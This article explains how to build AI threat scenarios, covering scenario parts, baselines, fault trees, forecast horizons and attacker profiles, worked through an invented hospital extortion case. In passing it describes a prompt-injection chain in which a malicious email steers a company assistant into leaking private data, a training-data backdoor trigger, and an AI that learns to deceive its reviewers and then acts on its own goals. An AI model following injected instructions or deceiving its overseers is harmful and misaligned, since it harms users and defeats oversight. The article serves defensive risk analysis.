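# Threat scenarios for AI systems: describing attackers, attack steps and likelihood at future dates

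## What a threat scenario contains and where the method comes from

A threat scenario is a written account of a possible attack that specifies the kind of attacker, the steps, the harm and the date by which it might happen. Security teams have long written such accounts to decide what to defend. AI developers and governments now use them to judge how a new AI system changes the danger from criminals, terrorists, hostile states or the system itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks. A model's ability to write working attack code is only the start of a scenario, because an attacker still has to use the code against a target and get past any obstacles before anyone is harmed.

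### The parts of a scenario

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, expect a well-formed scenario to name the hazard or attacker that starts the events, the conditions that must already hold, the events that follow in causal order, the barriers that might stop them, and the final harm. An estimate for a particular year also needs the date, the state of AI and of defences at that date, and a comparison with the same world without the AI.

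Take an invented case. Criminal groups use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision) to extort a company that runs hospitals, and emergency admissions stop for at least 24 hours. On a card, with the meaning of each entry beside it, the case looks like this:

| Part | Meaning | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Threat agent | The person, group, state or AI system that carries out the attack; many sources say "threat actor" | Criminal groups that extort companies for money |
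| Attack vector | The route by which the attack gets in or takes effect | A staff login, obtained with a deceptive message (phishing) |
| Attack chain | The ordered steps that must all succeed | Enter the network; reach the admissions systems; disable them and their backups; keep admissions shut despite the hospital's emergency procedures |
| Bottleneck | The step that stops most attackers or costs them most | Provisionally, disabling the backups |
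| Harm | The outcome that counts | Emergency admissions stop for at least 24 hours |
| Horizon | The date or period to which the likelihood applies | 2026, then 2030 |
| Assumed state | The AI capability, access to it and level of defence at the horizon | Agents that criminals can rent or download and that handle long stretches of an intrusion alone; hospital defences of that year |
| Baseline | The estimated risk without the AI capability | The same extortion without AI agents |
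| Uplift | The increase over the baseline that AI gives an attacker | The difference between the two |
| Likelihood band | A range of probabilities with a label, such as "unlikely" for 25 to 35% | Blank for now |
| Analytic confidence | How good the evidence behind the judgement is | Blank for now |

The last two entries stay blank until each step has its own estimate. Some estimates come from records of past attacks, and analysts get the rest through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. "Criminal groups" is also too broad, since it covers both amateurs and professionals. The US research organisation RAND grades attackers by operational capacity on a five-level scale from OC1 to OC5, where OC5 covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

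The baseline matters more than its place on the card suggests, because criminals were extorting hospitals before AI agents existed. A high likelihood of a closure in 2026 would by itself be little evidence about AI, since only the uplift, the increase over the baseline, is attributable to AI.

### AI as tool, target or attacker

In the hospital case, AI is the attacker's tool. People choose the victim and want the money, and the analyst has to estimate how much more quickly, cheaply or often they succeed with AI than without it.

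AI can also be the target. Suppose the hospital company runs an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can change bookings. An outsider with no AI of their own may get the assistant to follow instructions they hide in an email. The baseline here is the company's risk before it installed the assistant.

When an AI system is the attacker, it takes harmful steps that no person asked for. Touzet and colleagues outline one way this could happen. Training rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers, the system becomes deceptive, and it later takes damaging actions in pursuit of its own goals. Money doesn't explain the choice of victim as it can with human attackers, and data on past crime are of little use for estimating how often such attacks will happen. This attack could not happen without the AI, so the baseline risk is zero and all of the risk counts as uplift.

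Real attacks can combine these categories. For example, criminals might use their own AI agent to write the emails that mislead the hospital's assistant. An analyst can list that attack under either category but should count it only once.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

In security, a threat model describes the adversaries, attack paths and defences for one target. Microsoft's recent *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* uses the term this way. The team identifies the adversary, what the adversary wants, and how the system might help, intentionally or not. The result is mostly a set of design decisions, such as giving an agent access to fewer tools or requiring human approval before an irreversible action.

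In AI risk work, the same phrase usually means an account of how a capability leads to harm and how much harm results. Touzet and colleagues call the general activity risk modelling and divide it into building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and severity. They use "threat modelling" for the branch that involves an adversary who intends harm. They object to stopping at capability scores. A model's result on a hacking test is an input to the estimate, but it doesn't show who would use the model, against whom, or whether the defences would hold.

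Risk analysts have long distinguished a hazard, which is a source of danger, from the risk it poses. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use the example of the ocean, a hazard that is very risky to cross in a rowboat but carries very little risk for passengers on the Queen Elizabeth. An AI model's hacking ability is a hazard in the same sense.

A hospital's security team and a health ministry could each commission a "threat model" of AI-assisted extortion and get documents with almost nothing in common. The security team's would list weaknesses in its own network and what to do about them, while the ministry's would estimate the number of closures across the country and the share due to AI.

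Definitions also differ on whether accidents count. Microsoft includes harm without malice, such as when staff trust a wrong answer, while Touzet and colleagues reserve the term for deliberate attacks. An AI system that does damage while pursuing another goal fits neither description neatly. It still makes sense to treat the system as a threat agent, because it carries out the steps in the scenario and may work around the barriers.

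### Starting from assets, system design or scenarios

An analyst can begin a threat scenario with what needs protecting, a diagram of the system, or a story about an attacker.

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, all of the chip maker Intel, argue in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) for beginning with assets instead of a catalogue of attacks, such as ATLAS, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. They object that an analyst working from a catalogue must take one attack at a time, search the product for a weakness that would permit each of its steps, and search again for every new attack. The analyst also needs to see inside every part of the system, which few companies can do now that they buy datasets and trained models from elsewhere. And weaknesses in separate places, on separate infrastructure, may become dangerous only in combination.

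In one proposed method, the analyst works out once what an attacker could do to each asset. The method covers eight types of AI asset, including datasets, model parameters, inputs and outputs, and nine kinds of power an attacker might gain over one, from seeing how often the system uses it to changing it at will. For a bought-in model, the analyst records an assumption and a reason for it, such as the maker's reputation. Each known attack then has a short list of the powers it requires. For example, someone who wants to plant a backdoor in a filter that screens advertising images needs both to get a trigger pattern into the training images and to submit advertisements that carry it. When a new attack appears, the analyst checks its list against the powers already worked out for each asset.

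That reuse is an advantage when attacks change quickly. But the method only lists attacks that the system would permit, without indicating who would attempt them or how often, and it misses any attack that is not in the knowledge base. The argument for it is also based on worked examples, including a coding agent, rather than a trial against other methods. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining their asset-based approach with the attack catalogues.

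Microsoft gives the same advice about assets and warns that teams neglect abstract ones, such as users' trust. In the hospital case, for example, an inventory of servers and databases would leave out the asset at stake, the ability to admit patients.

Starting from system design means drawing the components and the data that moves between them, then checking each against a list of things that go wrong. The best-known list is STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It is good at finding a broken component, such as a mailbox without proper authentication, but it can miss an attack in which every component works as designed. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, describes a company assistant whose mailbox, document search, planning model and tools each pass inspection. A malicious email can still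 enter through the mailbox, resurface in a later document search, alter the assistant's plan and send private data out through a permitted tool. Schneider cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that required no click from the victim, as an example. Schneider attributes the miss partly to the list, which has no category for an attacker's instructions that persist and shape the system's later reasoning, and partly to analysts who apply it component by component. Analysts who apply STRIDE to the whole path see the problem.

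Schneider therefore starts from a concrete attack, follows it across the system, and asks at each point what would stop it and what happens if that fails. This reveals chains of attack steps. The method can miss attacks that nobody has imagined, so Schneider ends by checking the results against a standard list of architectural layers. The scenarios supplement the older methods.

In practice, the starting points overlap. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) built a tool that identifies the assets in a system diagram and looks up threats to each in public catalogues. They asked participants to recreate a threat model that experts had made for a healthcare data platform. They report that the tool helped, but concede that nobody can prove the experts' version complete. The tool relies on human judgement for likelihood. An expert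 gives low and high figures for the number of incidents and the loss from each, with a level of confidence, and the software simulates 100,000 outcomes.

Anyone who wants to estimate a likelihood needs a scenario, wherever the analysis began. A probability applies to an event, and "the admissions database" is not an event. For the hospital, the analyst chooses which harm to model by considering the assets, then takes the attack steps and barriers from the system diagram. The scenario puts these in order and adds an attacker with a reason to carry out the steps.

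### Where the method comes from

The scenario as a planning tool dates from the 1950s, when Herman Kahn and colleagues at RAND wrote out alternative paths to nuclear war for the US Air Force. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) describes a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Scenarios were useful because they made analysts work through details they would otherwise skip, and Kahn denied that they were predictions. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) recounts how Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell then changed the meaning of the term to alternative future states, however the world might arrive at them. A threat scenario for 2030 needs both a future state, which is the assumed state on the card, and a sequence of events within it, which is the attack chain. It also includes a probability,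 which Kahn and Wack would not have allowed and which planners still argue about.

Engineers independently began using probabilities. According to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*, Bell Laboratories developed the fault tree in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) explains the technique for NASA. The analyst starts with the unwanted outcome, the "top event", and works backward to its causes through gates, which require either all of the causes below them to occur (AND) or at least one (OR).

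For the hospital, the top event is 24 hours without emergency admissions. Suppose it requires the admissions software to be down AND the paper procedure meant to replace it to fail. The software may be down because the criminals locked it OR because hospital staff switched it off to contain the attack. This gives two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event: locked software with a failed paper procedure, and switched-off software with a failed paper procedure. Failure of the paper procedure is in both sets, so improving the procedure helps whichever way the software goes down.

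An event tree works in the other direction, starting from an initiating event such as a criminal obtaining a staff login. It branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier holds. Each probability is conditional on everything earlier in the branch. For example, the probability for the backups is the chance that they survive given that monitoring has already missed the intruder. Analysts often use an event tree for the sequence of events and a fault tree for the failure of each barrier.

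Both tools were developed for machinery, which, unlike an attacker, does not look for another way in. Touzet and colleagues note that phishing attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so a model that treats the next attempt as a repeat of the earlier ones will understate the chance of a breach.

The other difficulty is scarce data, which nuclear engineers faced in the 1970s. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used fault trees to estimate the odds of a meltdown. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history later published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that an outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and that the NRC disowned the executive summary. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk.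 The fault trees had identified relevant weaknesses, but the data could not support the confidence with which the summary presented the odds. Anyone estimating the likelihood of AI attack scenarios today is in a similar position.

Kaplan and Garrick wrote with that study's critics in mind. They define a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario becomes a triplet of a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x, and the risk is the full set:

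R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They reject calculating risk as probability times consequence. A guaranteed one-hour closure and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a 1,000-hour closure both give an expected closure of one hour, but a hospital would plan for them differently. Microsoft raises a related objection about AI products, where something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day.

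Kaplan and Garrick prefer to describe risk across the whole range of damage. They rank the scenarios from least to most damaging and add up the probabilities starting with the worst, so that Pᵢ = pᵢ + Pᵢ₊₁, with P_N = p_N. As long as the scenarios do not overlap, Pᵢ is the probability of damage at least as great as xᵢ. Plotted against damage, these sums form a risk curve. The probability of a hospital closure lasting at least 24 hours is one point on such a curve, and an analyst could add more points by repeating the estimate for six hours and for a week.

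Probability here means a degree of belief, so it can apply to an attack with no precedent. Kaplan and Garrick explain the scale by imagining a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident that it will happen as that a randomly drawn coupon will be numbered 632 or lower.

The reactor study's critics had also objected that any list of scenarios omits the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and add an "other" category with its own probability. The evidence for that probability always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. This fact is weaker evidence for AI-assisted attacks than for reactors, because attackers' tools change within months and the attackers had different tools during the period without such attacks.

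## Fixing the outcome, the date and the assumed state of AI

The hospital card defines the harm as emergency admissions stopping for at least 24 hours. After a real attack, two people could still disagree about whether this had happened, for example if the hospital turned ambulances away but kept treating walk-in patients, or if the company closed three sites for ten hours each. An analyst should decide how to count such cases before anyone estimates the scenario's likelihood, because afterwards people tend to interpret them in favour of their own estimate.

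### Writing an outcome that someone can check

A checkable outcome states an event, a size threshold, a place and a period. It should also name the record that will decide the matter. For the hospital case in 2026, the analyst might write:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2026, an extortion attack on a company that runs hospitals in the country stops at least one of its hospitals from taking any emergency patients, by ambulance or on foot, for 24 hours in a row, according to the health ministry's incident register.

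The version for 2030 changes only the year. The scope matters because the chance that at least one hospital company in the country suffers such a closure is far higher than the chance that a particular company does.

The outcome's wording doesn't mention AI, because investigators often can't tell whether intruders used an AI agent, and a forecast that depended on this would often be impossible to settle. The analyst instead works out AI's share by comparing the estimate with the baseline. If the attacker is itself an AI system, the outcome has to specify what evidence would show this, such as the developer's logs of the system's actions.

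Some numerical thresholds are hard to apply. In the published definitions for its advanced AI scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, counts misuse as large-scale if it causes more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion in economic damage or a change of more than 3% in an election outcome. Officials can count deaths, but they have no record of how people would have voted without the AI. Definitions can also change when people restate them. CFG defined a narrow American lead over China as less than one year, then described the same lead as at least a year when explaining which combinations it had ruled out. Copying the original definition is safer than restating it.

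The period also needs to be stated precisely. "In 2030" covers one calendar year, while "by 2030" covers the whole period from the date of the forecast, and readers differ on whether that period ends on the first or the last day of 2030. If an event has a steady 10% chance of happening each year, the probability that it happens in 2030 is 10%, and the probability that it happens between January 2026 and the end of 2030 is about 41%.

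Even careful forecasters can leave the outcome and the date unclear. The leading judgement in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in January 2024, is that AI will "almost certainly" increase both the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years. "Almost certainly" has a defined range on a UK government scale, so the probability is clear enough, but it is unclear what would count as the predicted increase. "Cyber attacks" could include every phishing email or only successful intrusions, and a single extra attack would count as an increase. Other judgements run "to 2025" or over "the next eighteen months", so an attack in mid-2025 falls inside some of the periods and arguably outside others.

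A checkable version has to split the sentence up. With thresholds invented for the purpose, it might read:

- From February 2024 to January 2026, UK organisations report at least 25% more ransomware attacks to the data protection regulator than in the previous 24 months.
- The median interruption to services in those attacks is at least 25% longer than before.
- In a random sample of those attacks, investigators find evidence in at least one case in five that the attackers used generative AI.

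The last item is there because attacks can multiply for reasons unrelated to AI. The NCSC analysts wrote that increases in volume, complexity and impact would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively, but a new criminal market or weaker policing could produce the same increases. Even with evidence that attackers used AI, the analyst still needs a baseline to show that it had an effect.

Narrowing the claims has drawbacks. Ransomware is only one kind of attack, and the count of reported attacks will rise if organisations become more willing to report them, even if the number of attacks does not. "Almost certainly" may also be too strong for the narrower claims, so the analyst has to estimate the likelihood of each one again.

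### What the assumed state has to specify

An analyst can't know what AI will be like in 2030, so they write down an assumed state of AI and estimate the scenario's likelihood given that state. The assumed state has to cover what AI can do, who has access to it, which safeguards apply and how far defenders have adapted.

Capability is easiest to define as the ability to do a specific task. CFG, for example, defines economically useful agents as ones that reliably plan and carry out well-defined cognitive tasks of more than five steps, of a kind common in low-to-average-paid jobs. For an attack scenario, the task should be a step in the attack, such as finding and disabling the backups on an unfamiliar network. How often an agent can do this is more useful to know than how well it does office work.

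A capability can exist for some time before attackers have it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when widespread products use it and when it measurably affects society. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Criminals might rent a capability, steal it or download it in an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. CFG tracks this last route by asking whether anyone has published the parameters of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. That is easy to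 check, but Sarma and colleagues warn that the amount of computation is a crude guide to what a model can do.

Safeguards depend on how an attacker gets access to a model. A commercial provider can refuse requests and close accounts, but someone who has downloaded a model can often remove its restrictions. CFG's test of whether guardrails are sufficient covers only closed models and biological design tools, so it could be met even while criminals were using open-weight models with no working guardrails. CFG covers open-weight models under a separate heading, so an analyst who borrows one definition also needs the other.

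The NCSC analysts expected better detection and more secure design to offset some of the effect of AI, and called for more work on how much. A short assessment can reasonably leave that question open, but a scenario that gives attackers the tools of 2030 and hospitals the defences of 2026 will overstate the danger.

For the hospital case, the assumed states might look like this (the entries are inventions for the example):

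| Question | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI do? | Agents work through an unfamiliar network for hours, but a skilled person has to step in at the backups | Agents carry out the whole intrusion, backups included; people choose the victim and negotiate |
| Who has access? | Any criminal group that can pay for an account or run a downloaded model | The same |
| Which safeguards apply? | Commercial providers block obvious attacks and close accounts; users of downloaded models can remove the restrictions | The same, with identity checks for the strongest commercial models |
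| How far have defenders adapted? | Most hospital companies monitor their networks, but many keep backups where an intruder can reach them | Most use AI to monitor their networks and keep a backup copy offline; some old admissions systems remain |

Readers can't interpret a likelihood if the analyst leaves out the assumed state of AI. The NCSC analysts assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" over the two years they assessed. They advised keeping this assumption under review, because a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malware and exploit unknown flaws. If they hadn't stated the assumption, readers couldn't have told whether the likelihoods already allowed for a breakthrough.

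Some simple arithmetic shows the size of the problem. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 30% without a breakthrough and 80% with one, and give the breakthrough itself a 20% chance. Their overall estimate is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%.

If one agency published the 30% and another the 40%, and neither stated its assumption, a reader would think the agencies disagreed even though they believed the same things.

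The assumption also has to be checkable, and the NCSC's is not. Its glossary defines transformative AI by its "transformative impact on society" and gives AGI as an example. An AI model could become better than any human at finding exploitable flaws without transforming society. The assumption would then still technically hold, even though the development that worried the analysts had happened. It would be easier to check the assumption that no AI system available to criminals can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software without expert help.

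### Dates, capability levels and contrasting worlds

There are three common ways to define the future state, and each puts the uncertainty about AI progress in a different place.

A calendar date is the simplest choice and suits annual budgets. But an estimate "for 2030" depends on an unstated forecast of AI progress, and such forecasts change a lot. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median date of 2060 for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task. In the 2023 survey, the median was 2047. The community median for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The wording of the question matters as much as new developments do. In the same 2023 survey, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

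An analyst who fixes a capability level estimates the chance of an attack once criminals have agents that can do a specified task, whenever that happens. If the timeline turns out to be wrong, only the date attached to the estimate changes. In the arithmetic above, a reader who thinks the breakthrough has a 50% chance instead of 20% can keep the 30% and 80% estimates and get 55% overall. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make the same point in *AI National Security Scenarios* about their scenarios for 2030. Choosing 2027 or 2035 instead would have made only one conceptual difference, which is how likely each capability level was.

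An estimate that assumes a particular state of AI must also specify the state of defences to hold when the timeline is wrong, because defences change on their own schedule. Agents that can disable backups would face different hospital defences in 2027 than in 2032. AI progress is also uneven, so a single "level" may hide the fact that a system is excellent at writing malware but poor at moving through an old hospital network.

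The remaining option is to use a small set of contrasting worlds. Cass-Beggs and da Mota built theirs for a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran it with Canada's Privy Council Office for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five paths for AI capability, from a stall to systems far beyond human ability, with two levels of human control and three numbers of leading developers (many, a few or one). They chose five of the 30 possible combinations. CFG began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. Its team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types.

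Scenarios that describe contrasting futures are useful when people can't agree on probabilities but still need a plan. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts this way. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and they can check whether any plan would work in several different futures.

The worlds are much less useful for calculating a likelihood. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme cases because planners neglect them. CFG left out worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible, but thought worlds with misuse were more relevant to policymakers. These are sensible reasons for choosing workshop material. However, an analyst can't get a probability for 2030 by weighting the chosen worlds and adding them up, because that requires worlds that don't overlap and that together cover every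 possibility, including unremarkable ones. Worlds can also go out of date. The stall scenario had AI in 2030 barely more capable than in 2025, but four leading developers released major new models within 25 days in November and December 2025.

For the hospital case, the most practical choice is to fix the date in the outcome and the capability level in the assumed state. The estimate then applies specifically to 2030, and a reader who expects faster or slower AI progress can see which assumption to change.

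### How two foresight exercises built their futures

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published its first list of threats for 2030 in 2022, after eight months of work with its own foresight group and experts from the EU's networks for incident response and cyber crises. *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (Mattioli and Malatras, 2024) describes how the agency reviewed the list a year later. The review mainly used a Delphi survey, in which experts give their assessments separately and can revise them after seeing the group's. Of the 33 experts ENISA invited, 24 logged in at least once between 25 September and 10 October 2023, and 13 completed the survey and returned to it repeatedly. Ten experts and practitioners then met online to review the trends behind the threats and ENISA's five scenarios of the world in 2030, one of which features eco-friendly smart cities.

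The survey ranked 21 threats by impact score multiplied by likelihood score. Compromise of software supply chains came first with 17.71, scoring 4.21 on each scale. "Abuse of AI" came ninth with 13.22, and "AI Disrupting/Enhancing Cyber Attacks" came sixteenth with 9.78, although experts considered both more likely than they had the year before.

These scores are not probabilities, and nobody will be able to check in 2030 whether a likelihood of 3.19 was right. The entry in second place, a shortage of skills, is a condition that makes attacks easier, not an event. The two AI entries overlap, since using AI to enhance an attack is surely an abuse of it, so the seven places between them are hard to interpret. The ranking also multiplies impact by likelihood, which Kaplan and Garrick rejected. Mattioli and Malatras report that two of the original top ten dropped out after one year. The ranking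 is a reasonable guide to which scenarios to write, but it can't supply their likelihoods.

A Norwegian study, *AI-Driven Cyberattack Risks*, went further in describing the attacks. Helgeland, Napirca and Radianti wrote it for the ISCRAM crisis-management conference in June 2026. Their search returned 305 records, and they reviewed 18 studies in full, looking for trends, early signs of change and unlikely but severe events. They then placed their scenarios on a grid with the attacker's skill on one axis and the sophistication of the AI tool on the other. In one scenario, a low-skilled criminal rents AI-powered ransomware. In another, a state-sponsored group breaks encryption with quantum computers and AI. In the last, a criminal syndicate releases a fully autonomous AI that plans its own attacks.

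Their table of assumptions is a good model for describing the assumed state of AI. For each scenario, it covers what the AI can do, whether attackers rent the tools or build them, how autonomous the tools are, whether defences are modern and what prevents defenders from using AI. Its weakest point is its dates, which are only "near future" and "far future". The autonomous scenario also assumes AGI, so no scenario covers an attack by a capable agent well short of AGI.

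Helgeland and colleagues deliberately assigned no probabilities. They described the scenarios to four experts and converted the answers to a common scale:

| Scenario | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented AI ransomware | High | High | High | High |
| Quantum AI attack | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Autonomous AI attack | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The experts' agreement on ransomware is weaker evidence than it looks, because criminals were already renting out ransomware and several of the experts based their answers on attacks they knew from the present. All four worked mainly on AI or data analysis, and one claimed only a general knowledge of cybersecurity. "Medium" meant that the expert believed the event would happen "sometime", so an expert could give that rating to an event they thought nearly certain by 2050 but almost impossible by 2030.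 The interviews are more informative than the ratings. For example, Expert 2 thought quantum AI attacks might come within five years if quantum computing and AI converged quickly, which is close to a usable conditional forecast.

### One to two years, or four and more

The best argument for a short horizon is that the assumed state of AI is close to what the analyst can already observe. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task, in human working time, AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of acceleration. At that rate, it grows about 3.3-fold in one year and 116-fold in four. If it doubled every five months instead, it would grow about 5.3-fold in one year and 780-fold in four. A modest error about the pace of progress therefore matters little over one year,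 but over four years it would lead the analyst to describe a very different attacker.

Forecasters also learn more from short horizons because they find out sooner whether they were right. Metaculus has a good record on short, well-specified questions. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this skill carries over to distant and vaguely defined events, and advise against placing much confidence in predictions of particular years. They propose forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. But in an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and experienced forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, including a test of mathematics, so short horizons don't guarantee accuracy.

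This evidence is mostly about AI progress, and applying it to attacks is an inference. The review is also not systematic. Language models drafted most of its text, while RAND researchers directed the work and checked the citations. Still, the argument about compounding uncertainty depends little on the literature.

Looking four or more years ahead is worthwhile when the response takes that long. Research programmes and large computing projects take years, and a defender who waits for a reliable forecast may have no time left to act on it. Some attacks also begin long before they cause harm. One expert in the Norwegian study believed that powerful states were already storing encrypted data to read once quantum computers could decrypt it. An estimate limited to the next two years would leave out that harm, even though it may only be preventable now.

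Sarma and colleagues want security policy to respond to capabilities that AI systems have demonstrated and to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared does more harm than preparing too early. They also present the objection that this argument, if relied on too heavily, can justify almost any amount of spending and draw money away from present problems. A hospital company faces the same choice on a smaller scale. The estimate for 2026 can inform this year's staffing and emergency drills. The estimate for 2030 is too uncertain for such detailed planning, but the company needs it, even as a wide range, if it is about to buy an admissions system that it will run for ten years.

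## Describing the threat agents

The "criminal groups" on the hospital card could be one person with rented malware or ten full-time professionals. The two would differ in how often they attack and how far they get, so the analyst has to choose between them before estimating any step of the attack.

### The attributes to record

A threat agent's profile covers what the agent wants, how skilled it is, how much money and time it can spend on one attack, and what access it has at the start. To estimate how many attacks to expect, the analyst also needs to know how many such agents there are and how many attempts each makes in a year.

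AI developers often leave out most details about attackers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared how twelve developers' safety policies describe the people who might misuse their models for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The policy from the developer Magic is the most specific. It describes an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Several other policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining these terms, and those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. As a result, two companies could both report that a model gives attackers little help while having very different attackers in mind.

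Zhang addresses this with a grid of six attributes, each with four or five tiers. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. The grid separates skill with AI from knowledge of the field, which is useful for the hospital case because AI helps attackers in different ways depending on which they lack. A gang may know a lot about breaking into networks but use AI only by typing requests, while a programmer who can retrain a model may never have attacked anyone.

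*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of agents separately from the number of attempts per agent, because AI may draw in new attackers and may also let each one attack more often.

The number of attempts is easy to get badly wrong. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), starts from a published count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If 3,000 people had carried them out, each would have made about 160,000 attempts that year. That figure is so high probably because the count included every phishing email or network scan. Working back from three or four successful attacks per person per year, the paper estimates about 35 attempts per person, or 350 for a group of ten. The two per-person figures differ by a factor of more than 4,000, almost entirely because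 of what counts as an attempt.

For the hospital case, an attempt is a sustained effort to get into one company's network. The profile for 2026 might look like this (all of it invented):

| Attribute | Hospital case, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Intent | Money; the group will close a hospital to get it |
| Skill | About ten experienced intruders who use AI agents but don't modify the models |
| Money | Up to $100,000 per attempt |
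| Time | Several weeks per attempt |
| Access | None at the start |
| Number of agents | 10 groups willing to attack hospital companies in the country |
| Attempts per year | 4 per group against those companies |

That makes 40 attempts a year. For the baseline, suppose 8 groups would make 3 attempts each without AI agents, or 24 a year. Some of the uplift in this scenario therefore comes from the increase in the number of attempts.

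### Why intent and capability need separate estimates

An attack needs someone who is both willing and able to carry it out, and AI mostly affects ability. Many people have the skills to attack a hospital's network but never would, including the consultants whom hospitals pay to test their security. Others would do it for the money but don't know how.

Analysts can measure capability by testing AI systems and studying past intrusions, but they have to infer intent from an attacker's demands, political situation and choice of victims. Intent can also change much faster than capability. A state may spend years developing the means to disable another country's hospitals, then decide within a day to do it.

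Even when an analyst estimates capability and willingness separately, one may depend on the other. Suppose 2,000 people have the skill to attack a hospital and 1 in 200 of them is willing, which gives ten attackers. AI then gives the same skill to another 20,000 people. Applying the old rate predicts 100 more attackers, but that rate describes people who spent years learning the skill and mostly have well-paid jobs to lose. The newcomers could be more willing, or they could lose interest after the first failure. The analyst needs to estimate willingness among everyone who would have the skill, but past data only cover the people who already had it.

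### RAND's five levels and the NCSC's three groups

The OC1 to OC5 scale comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which used it to work out how much security AI developers need against the theft of their trained models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reproduce the definitions unchanged:

| Level | Staffing and time | Budget for the operation | Existing resources | Typical agent |
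|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
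| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a range of professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
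| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The levels apply to operations, not organisations, so a skilled gang that sends the same malware to thousands of random addresses is working at OC1 or OC2. A group of ten people making 350 attempts a year can't spend several months and $1 million on each, so an analyst who combines the scale with a count of attempts will greatly overstate the threat by giving every attempt the full resources of OC3. The hospital gangs spend less than the OC3 maximum but more than OC2 allows, so their attempts count as OC3.

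RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers who vary in several ways at once. OC3 is the most awkward level. It groups a disgruntled employee with a criminal syndicate because defending well against either takes a similar investment. This grouping makes sense for planning security but much less for estimating likelihood, since the two differ in motive and number, and the employee may already have a login. The hospital company would need a separate scenario for its own staff.

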